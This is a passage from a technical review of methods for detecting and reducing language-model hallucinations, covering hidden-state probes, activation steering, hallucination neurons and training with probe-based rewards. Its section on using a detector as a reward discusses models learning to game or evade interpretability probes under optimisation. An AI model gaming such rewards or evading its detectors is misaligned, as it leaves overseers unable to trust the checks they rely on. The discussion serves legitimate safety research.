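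When the second check takes little compute, it may be better to run it on every response. Rathmayr's team combined their probe with LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks phrases a document doesn't support. The larger version of LettuceDetect had an AUROC of 0.864 alone, and averaging its score with that of the best probe gave 0.924. F1 rose from 0.792 to 0.820. They also tried routing, which sent only the responses with uncertain LettuceDetect scores to the probe and used the probe's score instead. Routing did worse than averaging. One likely reason is that it never rechecks responses that LettuceDetect misclassifies with high confidence.

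On a data-centre GPU, the probes took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response and LettuceDetect took 81, so a product could run both before showing an answer. Routing only flagged statements to a second check makes more sense when that check is a web search or a person, because checking every statement that way would be impractical.

### How often current models err and abstain

The leading models of 2026 differ a lot in how readily they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of one point. The firm publishes both models' net scores, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The other figures here follow from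 its definitions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model listed, and Carbon had the highest net score. Fable scores higher than Carbon only when the penalty is below about 0.54 points per mistake. With a three-point penalty, Fable would score 2 and Carbon 45.

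Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong responses among those that aren't fully right. Fable's rate is therefore about 69%, although only 22% of all its responses are wrong. This rate can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 4.2% for Astra. A model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

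Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the original benchmark (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rise to 54 probably understates the progress, because the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, a filter like the one Obeso's team tested would now do more harm than good. If it removed the same shares of right and wrong answers from Fable 5.1 as from Llama 3.3 70B, Fable's net score would fall from 46 to 27. The filter would raise Fable's score only if the penalty were more than two points, and Carbon's only if it were more than eight. In practice the filter might do even worse, because these models can already decline to answer, and their remaining errors are probably more confident.

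A new version of a model may abstain less than the previous one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on Artificial Analysis' benchmark but 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on its release. On a multilingual test, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, answered "unsure" 55% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. A developer should therefore measure the base rate again and reset the threshold whenever the model behind a product changes.

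On some tasks, the penalty for an error is much higher than one point. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes software for law firms. In this version, legal work with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Checking every flagged detail is easier to justify for such work than for trivia.

### Use in products

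No developer appears to have publicly documented a product that uses a hidden-state probe to catch factual errors, though companies may use such detectors without saying so. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra in live use, but for misaligned behaviour when the model uses tools. The hallucination section of the model's system card reports tests of the model and doesn't mention a detector that checks answers before users see them.

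Rathmayr's team has released its probes, which work on text from closed models, so access to hidden states is no longer the main obstacle. But those probes only find statements that a supplied document doesn't support, and their F1 is much lower where hallucinations are rare. For answers without a source document, the SimpleQA results are the closest published test of what a user would experience, and losing half the right answers would be unacceptable in most products.

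## Changing a model's activations to suppress false statements

The hidden states that a detector uses also determine what the model writes next, so researchers have tried changing them during generation, which is called steering. So far, steering has been much better at changing whether and how confidently a model answers than at making its answers correct.

### Adding, removing and rescaling

Steering usually starts with a direction, a list of numbers d as long as a hidden state. A common choice is a mean shift: the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of examples, such as true and false answers, scaled to length 1. While the model writes, a program changes the hidden state h at chosen layers and tokens. It can add the direction with strength α:

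h ← h + αd

It can also remove the part of h that already lies along the direction:

h ← h − (h · d)d

For a toy hidden state h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the product h · d is 1.9. Adding 2d to h gives (1.7, −1.0, 3.6) and raises the product to 3.9. Removing h's component along d instead gives (−0.64, −1.0, 0.48) and lowers the product to 0.

Some researchers instead multiply the activations of individual neurons by a factor α. Setting α to 0 switches a neuron off, and setting it to 3 triples the neuron's effect.

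To test a change to a model's activations fairly, researchers need to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals before and after the change, and check that the model still handles other tasks. They also need a control in which they shift the activations by the same amount in a random direction, because any large shift can change what a model writes.

### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt to steer a model towards true answers. They gave LLaMA 7B questions from TruthfulQA with true and false reference answers. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens, they trained a linear probe on the head's output to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many probes did little better than chance, but the best classified 83% of the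 answers correctly.

They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for each, found the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. As the model wrote, they shifted each chosen head's output h:

h ← h + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α is the strength of the shift. They chose α = 15, which moves each head's output by 15 standard deviations. The shift is the same for every token, so it takes almost no extra computation and can be built into the model's weights. But it is also just as large when the model's answer would have been right without it.

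The table shows the results on TruthfulQA. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The combined score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score well by answering "I have no comment", which counts as true.

| Model and method | True answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% | 30.5% |
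| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the questions | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, steered | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% |

Steering doubled Alpaca's share of true answers with almost no loss of informativeness. Vicuna also gave more true answers, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the combined score for truth and informativeness by the share of true answers. On LLaMA, putting a few example answers in the prompt matched steering on truth and beat it on the combined score, without requiring access to the model's internals.

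The gain depended on the direction of steering. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, steering raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while steering in a random direction gave 31.2%. But when the team compared the probabilities the models gave to ready-made answers instead of letting them write their own, steering raised LLaMA's accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%, and Alpaca's from 27.8% to 31.9%. These scores should have risen more if steering had made the models much better at telling true answers from false ones, so some of the gain in written answers may come from the models answering more cautiously.

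The same shift helped a little on other datasets. It raised LLaMA's score from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA when the model had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4. These tests also used ready-made answers, so they don't show whether the model would write fewer false statements.

Later work gives more reasons for caution. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA from word counts alone, so a "truth" direction learned from the benchmark's reference answers could partly reflect their style. They also cite Balepur and colleagues, who found that no single steering direction works across prompts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that directions extracted for the same trait under different personas affected behaviour differently. A direction found with a model's ordinary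 assistant persona may therefore work less well once a user assigns the model a role. Neither paper reran Li's experiment, though.

### The best direction for detection is a poor one for steering

Li and colleagues also tried steering with the probes' own weights, which are the best direction for separating true answers from false ones. This gave a combined score of only 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for steering with the difference between averages. In Lee's detection experiments, however, logistic regression clearly beat the difference between averages.

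A likely reason is that a probe can give large weights to hidden-state values that hardly vary, if they help it correct for other values. This is harmless when the probe only reads the hidden state, but pushing the state along those weights can produce combinations of values that rarely occur in the model.

Azizian and colleagues found that probes for different tasks have very different weights, but this doesn't show that a steering direction from one task will fail on another. For a probe fitted by linear discriminant analysis, the difference between averages is δ = Σw, where w is the probe's weights and Σ is the covariance matrix. With variances of 100 and 0.01, as in the example used for Ying's measure, the nearly opposite weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) correspond to differences between averages of (100, 0.1) and (100, −0.1), which are almost identical. Whether a steering direction carries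 over to another task therefore has to be tested separately.

### Removing the truth directions

If a truth direction controls a model's answers, removing it should change them. Ghosh tested this on models playing a European scholar in 1500, which made them call many more of that period's false beliefs true. Removing the truth directions reduced this effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of false beliefs the models called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%.

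A probe placed where the model gives its answer was hardly better for controlling what the model says. Its readings closely tracked the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh concludes that the persona also produces some other feature at that position, and that this feature is responsible for the effect. The probe could then detect the change in the answers while having little influence on it.

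The removal may also have been incomplete. Li's team trained a second probe at right angles to the first on the same attention head, and it still did better than guessing. Information about truth can remain after one direction is removed, and Ghosh tested only linear probes. The experiment studied answers given in character, and ordinary factual errors could depend more on the truth directions.

Changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because a shift of 15 standard deviations can have effects that the signal never has at its usual strength. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model normally uses it, while adding it is a better way to test whether it is useful for control.

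### Familiar names and the default refusal

Signals linked to refusal have been easier to use as controls. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

h ≈ Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + b

Each direction dⱼ is called a feature, aⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, most of the aⱼ are zero, so researchers can often work out what a feature responds to.

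Ferrando's team asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other across all four kinds of name. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

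The team then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Refusals fell greatly when the team altered the weights so the model could no longer produce this feature. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the team added the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

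Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to a review of their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model by default treats a question as one it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, switch this default off. If the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name activates these features but the model lacks the fact requested, the default may still switch off, and the model may confidently invent an answer.

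A model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* gives an Arabic example in which the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the model's entity features still worked, even though the stored fact was wrong.

These features could help stop a model from inventing an obscure person's birthday, but not from claiming that Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name is familiar, so the default refusal would be off whether the model went on to write "Chicago" or "Honolulu". Adding the "unknown" feature on every question would block the correct answer as well as the false one. Ferrando and colleagues made the model refuse a question about a well-known player this way.

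Steering towards refusal may also damage the answers the model still gives. The team found that the "unknown" feature weakens the attention heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Cheang's team blocked the same route to identify wrong associations. A model steered only partway towards refusal might therefore still answer, but with less of its stored information.

### Neurons linked to compliance

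Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a control among single neurons. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is":

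contribution = length of the neuron's part of the output ÷ length of the whole output

They then trained a linear classifier to pick out the contributions behind false answers. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushed most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights were the H-Neurons. Across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method selected between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, it selected about 35.

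The classifiers correctly judged 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They mostly also worked on biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right on only 43% of the questions about non-existent things, compared with 51% for the one that used random neurons.

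The team then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often a model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading document, dropped a right answer when the user objected, or obeyed a harmful request. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer for much the same reason it accepts a false premise.

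The effect was small and uneven. For each unit increase in the factor, compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 (apparently percentage points) in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. At that rate, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only 2 to 3 points. In some models, compliance fell at certain factors. Gao's team concede that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

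None of the four tests measures how often a model answers ordinary factual questions falsely. One of them counts following FaithEval's counterfactual documents as over-compliance, whereas Sharma's team counted *ignoring* them as a hallucination. Many products need a model that doesn't ignore the documents it is given. Switching off H-Neurons might make a model better at resisting false documents but worse at summarising a contract with unusual terms.

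### Do hallucination neurons exist?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked. On Gemma, it reached AUROCs of 0.81 for trivia and 0.97 for biomedical questions, using fewer than ten neurons for each type of question.

But the method did not reliably pick the same neurons. The team reran it on random resamples of the training data and compared the selections using the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69. Two sets of nine neurons that share six would score 0.5. No neuron was selected for all three of the team's question sets.

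The L1 penalty explains much of this. If several neurons rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and which one it uses can change with small changes in the data. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. These neurons do seem to carry a signal, but it is spread over larger groups, so a list of "hallucination neurons" depends partly on which data were sampled. This matters little for detection, but switching off the listed neurons to steer the model may leave others that have the same effect.

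The team also rescaled the neurons and measured accuracy:

| Change | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

On Gemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Cavus and colleagues take the drop from the selected neurons as support for the claim that they affect behaviour, because it was statistically significant. But the test compared the steered model with the unchanged one, not with the model whose random neurons were switched off. Neither switching off the selected neurons nor doubling their activations raised accuracy, which is discouraging for anyone who wants fewer errors.

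Accuracy can fall without an increase in false statements, because the team's scoring rule counts refusals as incorrect. A less compliant model that said "I don't know" more often would therefore score lower. Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would show whether switching off the neurons suppressed any hallucinations.

### Matching stated doubt to internal doubt

Steering can also make a model sound less sure when its internal signals indicate uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the uncertainty an answer expresses as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. For example, "Maybe Bournemouth" expresses more uncertainty than "Bournemouth". Another language model scored the uncertainty expressed in each answer.

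The team averaged a model's hidden states at the end of questions it answered with hedges or refusals, then subtracted the average for questions it answered confidently. Adding the resulting direction made the model hedge more, and subtracting it made the model hedge less. Subtracting it would be harmful, because the model would make the same errors without expressing doubt.

To avoid this, the method only ever adds doubt. For answers that a detector flags as likely hallucinations, it sets the strength to

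α = internal uncertainty − expressed uncertainty

with negative values replaced by 0 and large ones capped. Internal uncertainty is the semantic entropy of sampled answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If it is 0.8 and the expressed uncertainty is 0.1, the strength is 0.7. If the model already sounds less sure than its samples suggest, nothing changes.

The table shows averages over three sets of short factual questions. Before steering, nearly all the false answers were confident.

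| Model | False answers, before and after | False and confident, after | Right answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4%, 25.7% | 22.3% | 48.5%, 46.4% | 19.1%, 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9%, 35.4% | 29.1% | 45.3%, 43.4% | 7.8%, 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1%, 43.1% | 34.6% | 35.7%, 34.9% | 16.2%, 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7%, 27.0% | 23.5% | 64.1%, 62.9% | 6.1%, 10.1% |

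The number of confident false answers fell by about 30% on average. For every 1,000 questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave 67 fewer false answers and 21 fewer right ones, and about 34 other false answers gained a hedge. If right answers earn one point and refusals earn zero, the method raises this model's score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.31 points. The break-even penalty is about 0.16 for Mistral and Qwen and 0.44 for the larger Llama. The method loses far fewer right answers than the SimpleQA filter from Obeso's team, but it leaves most of the false ones in place.

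Disturbing the model in random directions also produced some of the improvement. On the smaller Llama, random vectors of similar strength lowered confident false answers on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the chosen direction lowered them to 19.0%. Random vectors achieved about three quarters of the chosen direction's reduction on TriviaQA, and between a third and two fifths of it on the other two datasets.

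Replacing the sampled answers with probes, which take little computation, also reduced the benefit considerably. When the probes predicted uncertainty from the hidden state at the end of the question, confident false answers on TriviaQA fell only to 22.3%. The probes kept most of the benefit on Natural Questions and about a third of it on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. A developer who chose steering to avoid sampling would therefore lose much of the gain on two of the three datasets, although Ji and colleagues describe the two versions as comparable.

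A hedging direction learned from TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other two datasets as directions learned from those datasets. This may be because hedging is worded similarly for any subject, whereas getting a fact right depends on what the model has stored about it.

Like semantic entropy, the method misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If the model wrongly says "Chicago" in every sample, the steering strength is 0. The method can also add doubt to right answers, because samples that give the same answer with different extra details may seem to disagree. The tests used only short answers, so they don't show whether the method could hedge one doubtful date in a page of text without making the rest sound doubtful.

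### Effects on other text

Li's team measured how much steering changed the models' predictions on ordinary web text, using the same kind of divergence that Obeso's team used to check their adapters. The divergence was 0.40 for LLaMA, 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. Obeso's adapters without a penalty had a divergence of only 0.105, which still made the model's answers noticeably worse. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that steering strong enough to change TruthfulQA answers also greatly changes predictions on unrelated text.

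Li and colleagues also report that Vicuna's average loss on the next token rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means that the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token roughly halved. But LLaMA's accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, so a multiple-choice test can fail to detect damage to a model's writing.

The neuron studies provide less evidence about effects on general ability. Gao's team chose how many neurons to select partly by how well the model still did on TriviaQA with those neurons switched off, which protects trivia performance but not necessarily other skills. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability, and they call doing so the most important next step for anyone who wants to steer a model with these neurons.

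Prompting is a hard baseline for all of these methods to beat. Example answers in the prompt matched steering on TruthfulQA, and in Kim's experiments, telling the model it could say "I don't know" sharply reduced persistent, confident errors. Prompts, like steering, can have side effects, but they work on closed models and are easy to undo. Developers should therefore try a prompt first, and adopt steering only if it removes more wrong answers for the same loss of right ones.

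## Training a model with its own detector as the reward

Steering has to run every time a model writes. A developer could instead use a detector during training to change the model's weights so that it makes fewer false statements. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

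Rewards for factual accuracy take a lot of work to produce. A program can check a mathematical answer in moments, but checking a biography takes a person or a model with web search. A probe trained on the results of such checks can stand in for them with much less work. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, was an early use of a probe in training. It aimed to make models less inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

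In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to hallucinations. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They reported that their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), reduced hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B by 58%, but most of that reduction requires a detector to keep running while the model writes.

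### From a flagged claim to a reward

Prasad's team used LongFact++, the prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote to draw out detailed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and labeled 65% as supported and 23% as not supported. The rest were unverifiable, and Prasad's team, unlike Obeso's, did not count them as hallucinations.

These labels trained the probes that run the following loop:

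1. Gemma writes an answer, and a probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. In a separate prompt, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A further probe estimates the probability that this passage resolves the error. There is one such probe for corrections and one for retractions, and both read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.
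5. Training updates the model's weights, but not the frozen copy's, to make high-scoring passages more likely.

Retracting is easier than correcting. Before training, Gemini accepted 69% of Gemma's retractions but only 15% of its corrections. The reward therefore favours corrections:

correction: clip(p)

retraction: 0.65 × clip(p − λ)

Here p is the probe's estimate, and clip replaces values below 0.1 with 0.1 and values above 0.95 with 0.95. The number λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the revisions and falls when they make up less. Maintaining the claim or revising it vaguely earns a reward of 0, and unreadable text gets a penalty of 0.2. The original Gemma judges whether the text is readable and specific.

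Suppose the model has written "born in 2002" and λ is 0.1. It might produce these four responses, with made-up probe scores:

| Response | Probe's estimate | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the year to 2001 | 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.42 |
| Says it is unsure of the year | 0.9 | 0.52 | +0.14 |
| Corrects the year to 2003 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Maintains 2002 | none | 0 | −0.38 |

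Training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. In the real runs, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and each of the 360 training steps used 32,768 responses.

### Where the 58% comes from

The full system keeps the detector running after training. When the detector flags a claim, the model writes 32 candidate revisions. The most common action among them wins, and the system inserts the candidate for that action with the highest probe score. The model then continues writing with the revision in view. Averaging the detailed results over three runs gives these counts per answer:

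| Stage | False claims per answer | Cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no revisions inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, revisions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting what the revisions resolve and spoil | 7.4 | 13 |

The last row subtracts 3.1 errors that the revisions resolve and adds 0.9 true claims that they wrongly change. The resolved errors stay on the page, each followed by a correction or retraction, so the number of false claims a reader would see falls by 45%, from 17.5 to 9.6. The reader would also see about six interruptions per answer.

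The largest part, 35 points, comes from the effect of inserted revisions on later text. A model that has just corrected a wrong date is less likely to build on it, and may also become more careful in general. Much of this effect needs no training, as a comparison of the different versions shows:

| Version | Model itself | Effect on later text | Revisions themselves | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
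| Original model, revisions not inserted | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6% |
| Original model, revisions inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31% |
| Trained model, revisions not inserted | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
| Trained model, revisions inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57% |
| Same, choosing from 32 revisions | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |

With revisions inserted, the original model already achieves 31 points, and training adds about 25. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, acknowledges that inserted revisions greatly benefit the untrained model, by 24.9 points. But Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, gives the 58% figure without mentioning the detector. A developer who downloaded only the trained weights should expect about 10%.

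Even that 10% is interesting, because training rewarded only the revisions, not the original answers. Learning to revise flagged claims seems to have made the model slightly more accurate before anything was flagged. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled revisions cut hallucinations by 39% in a single run with revisions inserted, but it didn't improve the answers the model wrote unaided.

Reinforcement learning first taught the model to retract its errors. Before training, the model resolved 17% of the errors that the detector caught, either by retracting or correcting them. After only 60 steps it resolved 53%, nearly all by retraction, and corrected fewer than 3%. By the end of training it resolved about the same share, 52%, but corrected 17%. After the first 60 steps, training mainly taught the model to correct errors instead of retracting them and to make fewer errors in its original answers.

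Prasad and colleagues didn't test whether they could get some of the same benefit by telling the original Gemma that it could say "I don't know", as Kim's team did with other models.

### Missed errors and spoiled facts

On the trained model with revisions inserted, the detector had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Of the errors it caught, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly, for example by correcting the wrong detail. Of every 100 false claims, the system fixed about 12, retracted 20, caught but mishandled 24, and missed 44. The missed errors may include many wrong associations, which Cheang's refusal training also did not remove, but the team did not separate these from other errors.

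After training, the model also maintained almost none of the true claims that the detector wrongly flagged, while the original Gemma maintained about 37% of them. This happened because maintaining a claim earned no reward, even if the claim was true, while any readable and specific correction earned at least 0.1.

This does limited damage on LongFact++, where over a quarter of the original model's claims are false, but it could do much more harm where errors are rarer. The detector wrongly flags about 1.8% of the claims that aren't false. If that rate and the recall stayed the same in a product where 2% of claims are false, the system would resolve 6 or 7 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 claims and change about 18 true claims. The revisions would spoil more true claims than they resolve false ones whenever fewer than about 5% of claims are false, although inserting the revisions might still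 prevent some later errors. Raising the flagging threshold would help, and so would rewarding the model for keeping true claims.

About 3% of answers went badly wrong when a revision contradicted the premise of the question. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first correctly withdrew a claim about a raid on a logging operation. It later wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting its claims. Prasad's team did not train the model with inserted revisions, but they expect that doing so would solve this.

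### The cost of the reward

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps took 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs and cost about $3,800. Using Gemini with web search to judge the same 9.8 million revisions would have cost at least $344,000, at $35 per thousand searches. Goodfire's claim that its reward is about 90 times cheaper comes from this comparison.

The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data that trained the probes. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 revisions. At the same price, with one search per request, this would cost roughly $58,000. With that cost included, RLFR would be five or six times cheaper than Gemini for one training run. The labels can be reused for further runs on the same model, so the advantage would grow with each run.

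An alternative that needs fewer resources is to ask Gemma to grade revisions from 1 to 10, but this worked badly. When the team chose among 256 revisions written by the original model, choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the caught errors, while choosing by Gemma's own grades resolved only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more. This further supports Orgad and colleagues' view that a model's hidden states contain information about errors that its answers don't reflect.

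### Side effects

A model can reduce its hallucinations by saying less, but the trained model made about as many claims as the original when it wrote unaided (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6). With revisions inserted, the number fell to 59.1. Prasad and colleagues attribute the drop to caution, though revisions also use up some of the answer's length limit. The drop explains little of the improvement, because the share of claims that were false also fell, from 28% to 16%.

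Gemini chose the trained model's unaided answers in 50.9% of 999 comparisons, so their general quality apparently did not suffer. However, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop of two points is unlikely to be chance if the team used them all. The paper still describes the trained model as similar to the original across all its benchmarks, and Goodfire's summary reports no degradation.

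Scores on the other nine benchmarks changed by one point or less. Some of them are weak evidence, because the team's test set-up seems to have missed many correct answers. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on the MATH problems in this set-up, while Google reports 83.8%. Scores this unreliable could make a loss of mathematical ability hard to see.

### One grader and one model

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the claims, labelled them for the probes, graded the revisions used in training and judged the final results, with the same prompts throughout. If Gemini tends to reject true but obscure details, the trained model could learn from the probes to avoid or withdraw them, and the final evaluation would count that as an improvement.

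Goodfire's team checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but the paper doesn't report how often their judgments matched Gemini's. Having people, or a model from another company, label a small set of answers would show how much the 58% figure depends on using Gemini as the grader.

The results also come from one 12-billion-parameter model and one set of prompts, written to elicit as many specific details as possible. A stronger model would have fewer errors to remove, and its remaining errors might be harder for a probe to detect. But it might also have learned more of the right answers and so make better corrections.

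Goodfire has reproduced RLFR on Silico, its own training platform, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong forum post about the method's risks. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Can a detector survive being a reward?

Training rewards a false revision as much as a true one if the detector gives both the same high score. With enough training, high scores could become common without the text becoming more accurate. The detector would then be of little use for assessing the trained model. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* makes this objection to Goodfire's research in general, arguing that optimising against a method for reading a model's internals eventually degrades the method. This worries safety researchers because they may need those methods to check for problems more serious than factual errors.

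The frozen copy is Goodfire's main protection. During training, the system runs the model's text through the original Gemma and reads the hidden states there, so the model can't raise its reward by changing how it represents the same text internally. It can only raise its reward by writing different text, and the checks for readable and specific revisions rule out some ways of doing that without improving accuracy.

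The results give some support to this defence. The share of caught errors that were resolved rose from 17% to 52%, according to grading by Gemini, not the probes. The flagging probe worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. When revisions were not inserted, its recall was 61% on the trained model and 62% on the original. The reward probes selected equally good revisions whether they used the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's.

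But that last comparison is a weak test. Choosing the best of 32 revisions raised the share of caught errors that were resolved from 17% to 31% before training, but only from 52% to 55% afterwards. With so little left to gain, a much less informative probe might have produced nearly the same result.

RLFR rewards the model for revising claims that the detector has already flagged, so the model has no direct incentive to evade the detector. Penalising the model for every flag would create that incentive, and the stable recall reported here doesn't show what would happen in that harder case. Prasad's team acknowledge that further optimisation could also make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour.

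*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests that the task itself helps, because a model can easily earn the reward honestly by stating what it knows and admitting when it doesn't know. It recommends keeping some measures out of training and choosing ones that don't share the weaknesses of the measure used as the reward. For RLFR, these could be human labels and a probe trained separately on different data.

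A probe that is accurate before training may not be a safe reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when the probe's score was added to the reward. The same pattern appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These are very small models on a narrow task, and the reward design differed from Goodfire's, so the result is more a warning about the general approach than evidence against RLFR.

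### Rewards from attention signals

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used a different internal signal for questions about supplied documents. Their system splits the work among three sets of adapters on one frozen model. One rewrites the question, another selects passages, and the last writes the answer. All three receive the same reward:

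R = F1 − 0.08H

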